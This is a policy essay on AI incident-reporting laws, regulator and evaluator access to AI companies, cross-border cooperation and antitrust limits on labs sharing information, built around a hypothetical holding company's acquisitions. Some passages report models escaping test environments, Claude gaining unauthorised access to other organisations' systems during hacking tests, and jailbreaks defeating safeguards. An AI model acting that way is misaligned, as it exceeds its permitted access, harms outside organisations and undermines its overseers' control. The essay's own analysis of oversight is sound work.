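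In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to more cases in which developers lose control of a model, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations followed dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the recommendations would widen the list of reportable incidents and cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7.

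### How wide a trigger should be

Newsom commissioned the California Report in 2024, after vetoing a stricter AI safety bill, and the report became the basis for SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues recommend in the report that regulators start with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because some reporting systems in other fields accepted so many reports that the important ones got lost. Regulators would then review the reports they received and widen the list as new dangers appeared. Developers would have to report, while users could do so voluntarily, which might reveal harms that no developer had noticed.

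Bommasani and colleagues expect the cost to companies to be modest, since a company has to report only when something happens. Authorities may pay much more: the paper cites an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits will far exceed that. They also warn that many people don't report even when they are required to, as with bad reactions to vaccines. They therefore expect reporting to work best when the reporter also wants the problem solved, or when a safe harbour protects the reporter from liability.

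Companies worry more about the later widening of the triggers. The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad or vague triggers would bury serious reports among minor ones and discourage companies from voluntarily sharing early warnings. Lawyers might indeed advise a company not to warn another firm if the warning could later count as proof that the company knew of a reportable incident. But OpenAI's May incident stayed out of public view when the mandatory triggers were narrow, so narrow triggers don't guarantee openness.

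A trigger can also be broad without being vague. For example, a law could require developers to report whenever one of their models enters another organisation's computers without permission. This rule would cover many more incidents than SB 53 does, including the one at Hugging Face, and developers could easily tell whether it applied.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected even to the narrow version, arguing that SB 53 makes developers spend time on hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable harms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). This fairly describes the risk assessments the law also requires, but it hardly applies to incident reports, most of which are required only after someone has been hurt.

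### Events and running totals

All the triggers discussed so far are event triggers, which apply when something happens. A threshold trigger applies when a total passes a set value, even if each addition was harmless. Slow accumulation may never produce an event, so reporting it requires a threshold trigger.

SB 53 uses thresholds only to decide which companies it covers. When the state checks whether a developer's revenue exceeds $500 million, it adds the revenue of every affiliate under common control. So California's legislators have already written a rule that treats a corporate group as one party, but they applied it to AI developers and not to their customers.

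Bommasani and colleagues note that thresholds draw a sharp line although risk usually rises gradually, and that lawmakers tend to choose measurable quantities even when these match the risk poorly. Computing power is one such quantity, because a more efficient developer could build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations.

### Suspicious activity reports

US banks must report both suspicious transactions and cash transactions above a fixed threshold. A bank must file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime. It normally has 30 days to file after detecting the facts behind the report. It must also report cash transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not they look suspicious, and must count smaller transactions together if it knows they belong to the same person.

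Both reports go to FinCEN, which keeps them in one database. An investigator can search for a name and find reports from banks that never contacted each other. None of the AI laws creates a comparable database of reports about customers.

In the 2023 fiscal year, FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions. The best-known figures on their use come from a survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks. In 2017, the banks' systems produced about 16 million alerts, from which staff filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Investigators followed up on about 4% of these reports, or roughly 26,000, which is about one for every 600 alerts. The banks spent $2.4 billion and employed more than 14,000 people to combat money laundering that year.

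The banks have an interest in making the system look wasteful, and their 4% counts only cases in which investigators followed up with them. An investigator who found a useful name in the database might never contact the bank. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that 72% had used bank reports in their investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both findings can be true, since a large database can help many investigators even if they never open most of the reports in it.

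Banks also file reports mainly to protect themselves, which is known as defensive filing. A bank can face an enormous penalty for missing a money launderer, but it pays only for staff time when it files pointless reports. In 2024, for example, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures that included leaving most of its transactions unmonitored. The economist Előd Takáts has shown in a theoretical model that higher fines can make defensive filing worse, because banks start to report almost everything and the authority can no longer tell which reports the banks take seriously.

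Under-reporting is probably the greater risk in California, where a $1 million fine is small for a company with billions in revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover gives providers a stronger reason to report doubtful cases, which could lead to over-reporting. Either problem would get worse if a law required AI companies to report "suspicious" concentrations of power, because no one has defined what those look like.

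### The 12 purchases under each law

SB 53 would not require anyone to report the holding company. Nobody has died and no model has escaped control. The company spent $480 million, but the sellers received that money in exchange for their firms, so it isn't a loss of property. Even if the purchases later drove down competitors' share prices, that loss wouldn't count as damage under the law. The definition of catastrophic risk also requires a single incident, whereas the company made 12 purchases over three years.

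The RAISE Act gives the same result because it uses the same definitions. Its reporting duty applies to developers, and the holding company isn't one, even if it and its 12 subsidiaries count as one "person" under the Act's definition, which includes groups acting in concert.

A purchase doesn't disrupt a grid or damage property, and a large market share probably doesn't breach a duty under EU law that protects fundamental rights. The Code of Practice mentions concentration of power among the risks that providers may consider when they assess a model. But that assessment covers what the model could do in general and wouldn't lead provider A to examine 12 particular customers.

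If one of the 12 firms later used an AI model to write faulty software and caused a lasting blackout, the model's provider might have two days to report it under the Code. The report would describe the model's part in the blackout, but the AI Office might not learn from it that the same owner controlled 11 similar firms.

The banks would not have to report anything either, because they had no reason to suspect a crime and companies pay for acquisitions by bank transfer, not in cash.

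### What a threshold rule would have to count

A law could require a report once spending on acquisitions in one industry passed $300 million, the figure in the share-swap rule that the SEC withdrew. Whether such a law would catch the purchases would depend on whose spending it counted and over what period.

| What the rule adds up | Largest total | Passes $300 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Each subsidiary separately | $40 million | No |
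| All purchases in one country over three years | $160 million | No |
| The whole group in one calendar year | $160 million | No |
| The whole group over two calendar years | $320 million | Yes, at the eighth purchase |
| The whole group over three years | $480 million | Yes, at the eighth purchase |

The rule therefore has to trace ownership up to the parent company, include purchases abroad and cover at least the previous two years. Existing merger rules mostly apply to one deal at a time. In the United States, for example, a buyer generally has to notify the authorities in advance only if a deal is worth more than about $134 million, over three times the price of each of these firms.

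Market share would be a more direct measure of power. If the 12 firms are equally large and the company started with no market share, each purchase adds 3.75 percentage points, and the seventh would take it past a 25% threshold. But someone would first have to define the market, and if it included all industrial software, the company's share might be tiny. Spending is a cruder measure, but an accountant can total it without defining a market.

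Provider A would be a poor choice to count the deals. A buyer may value 30 firms to purchase 12, and A doesn't see which deals went through. Other providers would also have to keep totals in case the buyer moved its work to them, and an authority would have to combine the totals without counting the same deal twice.

Companies that host models could more easily report overall use. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that these companies periodically publish adoption figures for the models, which would cover some use of open-weight models that developers can't see. The figures might show that buyers increasingly use AI to value software firms, but they wouldn't identify any particular buyer.

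The holding company already knows the price, date and subsidiary involved in each purchase. The SEC's proposal made the investor rather than its banks responsible for reporting, and a rule for acquisitions could likewise require the buyer to notify a competition authority when its group passes the threshold. The holding company would file one notice, at its eighth purchase, and AI companies would not have to read or keep prompts for this purpose.

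Some buyers would stop just below the reporting threshold. After seven purchases, the holding company would have spent $280 million and gained about 26% of the market without having to report. Bank customers similarly split cash deposits to stay below $10,000, which the United States made a crime in itself. A merger rule could forbid buyers to divide or delay purchases to avoid reporting, but it would be hard to prove why a company waited six months to buy a competitor.

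The rule would also cover harmless groups, so the authority would need staff to read the notices and decide which to examine further. In the holding company's case, the notice would arrive at the end of the second year, when most of provider A's valuations would be gone. To learn the purpose of the purchases, the authority would have to start with the company's own files.

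## Regulator access and cooperation across borders

An authority that can inspect a company's records doesn't have to rely on the company to notice a problem and decide that the law requires a report. During 2026, governments and outside evaluators gained much more access to AI companies. Nearly all of that access covers the models and how the companies build them, rather than what customers do with them. Competition authorities do examine buyers, but they usually hear about a small purchase only if someone complains.

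### What outsiders find when they look

The best evidence that access matters comes from METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models. In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks its models posed, and three METR researchers read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) sided with Anthropic, as a best guess, in calling the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples withheld from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence had.

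The three researchers had fairly modest access. They saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, though it did neither.

Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks for an assessment of how quickly Anthropic's research is speeding up, and METR also interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of the same work, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also drew on non-public material and concluded that Anthropic's February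 report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk.

A company can also discover incidents it had missed just by preparing its records for an outsider. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff found a set the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

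All these discoveries concern one company's models and practices. An inspector who could read every log at provider A would still find only valuations from the holding company's subsidiaries. The cloud host, the lobbying firm and the holding company have the rest of the record.

### The EU AI Office

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information isn't enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself. It may do this through the provider's programming interface or ask for deeper access, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to help. A panel of outside scientists can also alert the Office to a risk. A provider that refuses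 access or supplies false information can face the same maximum fine as for other breaches.

No demand or evaluation under these powers appears to have become public by early December. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and the Office must protect the trade secrets it sees, so it may have asked for documents without announcing it.

The powers cover the model and how the provider handles it. Customers matter under the Act mostly for how many there are. For example, when the Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk, it can consider whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Provider A would include the holding company's European subsidiaries in that count without naming them. The Office could probably demand customer records if it needed them to check whether A was managing its risks properly, but one customer's share of the grid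 software market would hardly justify such a demand.

### Testing agreements in the United States

The US government's access to AI models depends on agreements with their developers. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government evaluate new models before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the evaluations, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The center's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, made similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, which gave it access to major models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

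In November 2024, the American institute and its British counterpart published their first joint evaluation, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 36% of the apprentice-level hacking tasks, and jailbreaks produced answers its safeguards should have prevented, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The testers wrote the prompts and scored the answers themselves, so they learned nothing about what Anthropic's customers were asking. The 2026 agreements have the same limit because they cover models but not customers.

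### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies permanently. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his September essay proposed giving them ongoing access like an employee's so that they could check whether a company follows the safety practices it describes and report incidents. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation.

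By then, Anthropic had already given METR access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report, needs permission to publish.

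News reports differ on whether METR can see Anthropic's customer data. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that this data is off limits, but CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists it only among the things Anthropic may redact from publications. Even if METR's staff can see some customer records, they have been asked to assess the company's models and safety practices, not to work out which customers share an owner.

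Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access and compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against the company, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Bank examiners also work for a public authority, whereas AI companies choose their own evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but depends on the companies for access and free use of their models.

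Redactions further limit what the public can see. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's many cuts to METR's November findings made the findings harder for others to check. He defended the cuts by saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a reasonable argument for withholding details from the public, but a weaker one for withholding them from a government.

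Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September under which each should have an outside auditor or evaluator check its safety controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new legal duties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor. Each company could therefore have a different auditor, who would see only that company.

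One evaluator can work across several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside the companies might get out of control. A similar team could in principle compare customer records across companies. The companies would be much less willing to allow this, because the records would reveal their customers' business as well as their own.

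### Records held by cloud hosts

Cloud hosts know who pays and sometimes what the customer asked, but an investigator learns little from their records about how the model works.

US criminal investigators can use a subpoena to get an account holder's name, address and means of payment, but they generally need a warrant for stored content. A judge issues a warrant only on probable cause to suspect a crime, and the holding company has committed none. The investigator also has to name an account. An investigator who knew about one subsidiary could ask the host who pays its bills and then look for other accounts with the same payer, but no authority routinely searches hosts' records for groups of related customers.

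The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer questions for a study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of an offence. In January 2024, it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, asking about investments and partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. The answers gave one authority a view of several providers and hosts together. The study covered the companies' dealings with one another, but a similar order could ask about groups of customers.

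| Form of access | The model | The customers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, including source code if needed | Mostly as totals |
| US testing agreements | Yes | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, along with internal safety practices | Not part of their task |
| Legal demands to a cloud host | No | Yes, for accounts the investigator can name |
| FTC studies | Whatever the questions cover | Whatever the questions cover |

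### Authorities that add up holdings

Some authorities already add up what one party owns. The US rule on disclosing stakes above 5%, for example, treats investors who act together as a single investor. The Securities and Exchange Commission has long required large investment managers to list their US shareholdings every quarter, whichever brokers they used. But these rules apply to listed companies, and the 12 software firms could all be private.

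Merger control applies to private firms too. Suppose the three countries in the example are the United States, Germany and Britain. The holding company is American and has no other business. Each firm it buys has annual sales of $15 million, and the three national markets are the same size. The 45% share across all three countries is then 45% in each, or 11.25% per firm.

| Country | Main test | Result for the purchases |
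|---|---|---|
| United States | A deal worth more than about $134 million | No notification, since each deal is worth $40 million |
| Germany | Combined worldwide sales above €500 million, with German sales above €50 million for one party and €17.5 million for another | No notification, since the whole group's sales are about $180 million |
| Britain | A share of supply of at least 25% that the deal creates or increases, if one party has UK sales above £10 million | The authority may review the third and fourth purchases, but the buyer need not notify it |

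Germany also has a test based on price, but its €400 million threshold is ten times too high to matter here. The EU's own thresholds start in the billions. EU law treats several deals within two years as a single merger only if they are between the same buyer and seller, and the holding company bought each firm from a different owner.

The buyer's share would be large enough to worry an American authority that looked. US agencies measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding up the results. If firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the total rises by

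(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*.

Before its third American purchase, the holding company has 22.5% of the market. Adding a firm with 11.25% raises the total by 2 × 22.5 × 11.25, or about 506 points. Under their 2023 guidelines, the US agencies presume a merger is harmful if it gives the buyer more than 30% of a market and raises the total by more than 100 points. This purchase would give the company 33.75%. The agencies can challenge a deal of any size, even after it closes, and the guidelines let them examine a series of acquisitions together, but they have no notice that the third purchase has happened.

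Past cases suggest that regulators may notice a problem very late. The FTC sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners in 2023, accusing it of buying more than a dozen anaesthesia practices in Texas over about a decade and raising prices. In Britain, large groups owned about 10% of veterinary practices in 2013 and almost 60% ten years later. The Competition and Markets Authority had examined some of the deals, but it did not open a review of the whole market until September 2023.

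An authority can get the full list sooner by asking the buyer. In 2020, the FTC used its section 6(b) power to question Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft about purchases they hadn't had to report. It counted 616 worth at least $1 million each between 2010 and 2019, excluding patent purchases and deals to hire a firm's staff. The FTC needed no AI records to do this, but it chose five of the most closely watched companies in the world, and it would have had no particular reason to question the holding company.

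Germany's competition authority has a power designed for this problem. After studying an industry, it can order a company to report every acquisition in that industry of a firm with sales above €1 million, for three years. The order applies only if the buyer has German sales above €50 million. If the holding company owned three German firms with sales of $15 million each, it would fall below that threshold and could buy a fourth without filing anything.

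Foreign investment rules might cover the German purchases instead. Buyers from outside the EU must notify the German economics ministry before taking 10% or more of a firm that develops software specifically for running critical infrastructure, whatever the price. If the four German firms fit that description, the ministry would receive four notices naming the same American parent. But it would be checking for security threats, and it would not know about the eight purchases elsewhere unless it asked.

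### Records and computing power abroad

Even when an authority knows which records to request, they may be in another country. In 2018, during a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin, the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act. It requires providers subject to US law to produce data they control in response to a valid order, wherever they store it. A US court can therefore still order such a provider to produce a subsidiary's logs after they are moved to Europe.

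Other countries may forbid the disclosure. Under EU privacy law, a foreign order alone doesn't normally justify handing over personal data, and the request should come through a treaty. A French law bars companies from giving commercial documents to foreign authorities as evidence except through official channels. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that American courts could order companies to produce such documents anyway, so a company can face a penalty whichever country it obeys. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving foreign police or courts data stored in China without the government's approval. If a party used DeepSeek's own service for one stage of its work, Western investigators would find that part of the record almost impossible to obtain.

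Competition authorities also limit what they tell one another. US agencies can't pass a company's merger filing to a foreign authority unless the company agrees. Large buyers often agree because they want several reviews to finish at the same time, but a buyer that has filed nothing has no reason to agree.

Computing power rented abroad raises a similar problem, because the customer, the machines and the company that owns them can all be in different countries. The US chip rule of November 19, 2026 addresses this by applying to chips wherever they are, so an overseas data centre may need an American licence to rent significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The US government can therefore learn about a customer that has never dealt directly with an American firm.

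Licence applications will cover customers and computing power, but not the models those customers run or the prompts they send. To catch a company that rents a little computing power from each of many data centres, officials would also have to add up its rentals. The holding company has no Chinese parent, so none of its computing would appear in these records.

Companies' own rules are no substitute for cooperation between regulators, because they differ from company to company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes a reply in which Amodei wrote that, as far as he knew, Anthropic was the only frontier company refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled firms that buy through third countries. A firm that Anthropic turns away can try its competitors, which may not know about the refusal.

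### What the Paris Call and the UN proposal require

Two international initiatives in November 2026 raised hopes of closer cooperation. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

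A signatory that took the promise about alerts seriously might warn others of a dangerous incident sooner than the law requires. The promise doesn't cover customer records or ownership, and a lawful purchase is not an incident.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His call does not yet oblige anyone to share information. Governments would first have to agree on what the overseers may see, and the countries with the leading AI companies have the most to lose from granting broad access.

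According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline too is for incidents, but this smaller step may matter sooner because it would connect the two countries with the most advanced AI companies, and neither country signed the Paris Call.

### How bank supervisors share a view

Bank supervisors have a more demanding arrangement, partly because of an early failure involving the Bank of Credit and Commerce International. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, a major subsidiary was in the Cayman Islands, and much of its management was in London. No authority supervised the whole group, and until 1987 different accounting firms audited its two main subsidiaries. Supervisors from several countries began meeting in the late 1980s to compare what they knew, but they still relied heavily on the bank's own accounts. The supervisors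 closed the bank in July 1991, after its auditors reported massive fraud.

The following year, the Basel Committee agreed that one home authority should supervise each international bank's worldwide business. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments extended the use of supervisory colleges, which are standing groups of the authorities responsible for one bank. The supervisor in the bank's home country chairs the college and invites supervisors from countries where the bank has important subsidiaries. The members sign confidentiality agreements, exchange their findings and discuss the risks to the whole banking group. Within the EU, they also try to agree on how much capital the banking group must hold, and the European Banking Authority can mediate if they disagree.

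Supervisory colleges work because banks need licences. Each supervisor already knows which local bank belongs to which group, and can demand the bank's records or restrict its business if it refuses. AI providers need no comparable licence in most countries. The main obstacle to copying the model, though, is that a college oversees a bank and not the bank's clients. The largest banks serving the investment firm Archegos all had international supervisors, yet nobody added up what Archegos held across them. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had a college, neither college would see what a client was doing across both companies.

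A college for the holding company would be more useful. The three competition authorities would be its members, and the American one would chair it. Each would bring the ownership records of four firms, so at their first meeting they could put together all 12 purchases, the $480 million and the 45% share without reading any prompts. But supervisors set up a college for a bank because they already know it operates in several countries. Each competition authority would first have to discover that its four local firms have the same owner, and then ask what else that owner has bought.

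## Competition law and cooperation among rivals

Competition authorities could do more with the combined records on the holding company than anyone else, but they also enforce the law that makes AI companies wary of combining records. Provider A and the cloud host compete for customers, so if they discuss one, a court may later have to decide whether they were being careful or agreeing not to compete. In 2026 the largest AI companies disagreed publicly about whether they need a new law before they can talk without legal risk.

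### What rivals may not agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute on this subject, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Because the offence lies in the agreement, a company may generally turn away a customer for its own reasons but can break the law by agreeing with a competitor to do so.

Exchanging information is risky because it can have the same effect as an agreement. If two providers tell each other what they will charge next spring, both can keep their prices high without promising anything. A provider that knows which customers its rival serves can avoid competing for them. A joint refusal to serve someone, which lawyers call a group boycott, removes the alternatives that competition is meant to provide.

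US courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Companies can't defend these by pointing to good intentions. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", examining their purpose and effects to decide whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

A safety purpose is only a limited defense for agreements among competitors. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court held that the rule of reason is about effects on competition, and that companies can't use it to argue that competition itself is bad for the public.

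The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring cases, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. A reassuring statement from the federal agencies therefore never fully protects a company.

### A warning, a name and a joint refusal

Suppose a provider discovers a new jailbreak and describes it to its rivals. The description contains nothing about prices or customers, and it helps each recipient improve its product. A court would weigh the effects and probably find no violation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, expects most joint testing and sharing of incident reports to be lawful under the same analysis.

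Sending a customer's name is riskier, though there is some precedent for it. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed cement manufacturers to exchange information about builders who ordered more cement than their contracts entitled them to, and about customers who hadn't paid. The manufacturers were protecting themselves from fraud and had not agreed on what to do with the information. Provider A could rely on this case if it warned rivals about a fraudster. But the holding company hasn't defrauded anyone, and its name would also be a useful sales lead for the cloud host. A court would ask why A sent the name and what the host did next.

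An agreement to cut the customer off is the riskiest of these acts. Courts once condemned nearly all boycotts outright. Since the 1980s the Supreme Court has mostly reserved that treatment for companies with market power that try to shut out a competitor, so a court would probably weigh the effects of refusing the holding company. A and the host could argue that they were protecting competition among grid software firms. But the Court rejected a comparable attempt at private enforcement in 1941, when dress designers jointly refused to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs. The designers could not set up their own system for punishing the copying even if it was illegal, and the holding company's purchases may not be illegal.

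Competition law is strictest when the customer is also a competitor. Alibaba and Moonshot, which Anthropic accuses of copying Claude through fraudulent accounts, make rival models. Each American lab can ban such accounts for breaking its own terms, but an agreement among the labs to ban them would look much more like the boycotts that courts still condemn outright. A mistaken joint ban could also ruin an honest start-up that buys access from several labs while building its own model. The same problem could arise even with the holding company, because some cloud hosts sell industrial software and would gain if a competitor lost its AI tools.

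Companies appear to hold back from cooperating because of competition law. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify copying and had not discussed how to counter it.

### Protections already on the books

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that competition law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. They had found that some companies were reluctant to share warnings because their lawyers had advised against it. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement concerned technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, customers or business plans.

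Congress went further 20 months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, private companies do not violate competition law when they exchange signs of a cyber threat, or help each other deal with it, for cybersecurity purposes. Unlike the agencies' statement, the Act also protects them against private lawsuits. It does not permit boycotts or the exchange of price information, customer lists or plans for future competition.

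The Act has become unreliable because Congress keeps renewing it for short periods. It lapsed on October 1, 2025. Congress revived it that November, and the current extension ends on December 11. ArcaMax reported in June that objections to the federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay a longer renewal.

For cooperation outside cybersecurity, companies used to rely on guidelines that the two agencies issued in 2000. These set out "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone, for example if the participants together had no more than 20% of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they no longer gave reliable guidance, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). In its reply, the Competitive Enterprise Institute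 (2026), a free-market group, asked for guidance on AI safety and security. No replacement appears to have been published by early December. Felstead doubts that the old market-share limits would have helped the leading AI companies.

The European Union has no special exemption for AI safety either. Article 101 of its founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition by their "object" or their effect. Exchanging plans for future prices usually counts as a restriction by object, so the European Commission doesn't have to prove that it caused harm. Companies can still defend an agreement by showing that it brings benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable and that enough competition remains. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on "horizontal" cooperation between competitors explain how it applies these tests. A separate regulation automatically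 exempts some joint research, but for competitors it generally applies only up to a combined market share of 25%, which the largest AI companies could easily exceed together.

### Felstead's proposals

Felstead, a lawyer and AI policy fellow, argues that commercial pressure may lead AI companies to neglect safety and that working together could relieve that pressure. Felstead concedes that legitimate safety work may not break existing law, but argues that companies can't be sure of this, and that an investigation takes time, costs money and damages their reputation even if they win.

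Joint pauses are the hardest case in Felstead's paper, which examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the proposal, a developer would stop work on a model that failed a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers would stop work on similar models. If each developer pauses on its own initiative, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they sign a contract to pause together, they are restricting output, which courts normally condemn outright. They might instead each hire the same auditor and promise to pause whenever it reports a failure at any of them. Felstead thinks a court could then be persuaded to weigh the effects, because the auditor would be independent and apply objective tests. Developers that pause because a law requires it do not violate competition law.

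Refusing a customer raises similar issues. Provider A can close the subsidiaries' accounts on its own, but agreeing with the cloud host to close them is risky under competition law. A common auditor who told both companies when to act would reduce that risk but not remove it. A legal order would protect both companies, but no authority has a reason to issue one against a company whose purchases it hasn't examined.

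Felstead considers several reforms, including new guidance from the agencies and a broader National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act guarantees that joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses for ventures that notify the government. It already covers much joint testing, but it requires a contract and excludes agreements that restrict what members sell. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to sue over a plan. The department may decline to answer, and it can change its mind later. Felstead suggests that fear of an unclear answer may be why AI companies hadn't asked for a letter.

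The paper is most favourable to the Law Reform Institute's May 2025 draft exemption, which is modelled on the 2015 Act. It would let companies exchange "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" to prevent, investigate or mitigate such a risk. The government could still go to court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

### Whether the exemption would cover power concentration

The scope of this wording depends on the meaning of "frontier model risk", and Felstead quotes the operative clause without a definition. A broad reading could include any serious harm to which an advanced model contributes. Provider A might then argue that its model helped the holding company take control of a market. But an ordinary accountant could have done the same valuations, so the purchases hardly depend on a frontier model. Felstead's list of catastrophic risks, which includes weapons, cyberattacks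 and loss of human oversight, also suggests a narrower reading. Felstead comes closest to discussing power concentration in a footnote citing a paper on how a small group could use AI to stage a coup.

A later bill settles the question by listing the risks it covers. Senators Schiff and Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on July 23, after the Law Reform Institute had given their offices advice. The bill names six risks:

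- theft, copying or use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in ways that significantly threaten national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of operational control over it
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the dangers above
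- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates such a danger or benefits one of the four countries

The infrastructure clause comes closest to covering the holding company, whose firms maintain software for electricity grids. But the utilities still run the grids, and a change in who owns their contractors is not a disruption. The holding company is American, so the clauses on foreign countries don't apply. Provider A would also have to prove that it shared the information in good faith and almost entirely to reduce a listed risk.

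The bill and the 2015 Act both rule out boycotts and exchanges of price information, but only the Act also rules out exchanges of customer lists. Under the bill, companies could therefore probably share the names of accounts they suspect of copying a model for a Chinese lab.

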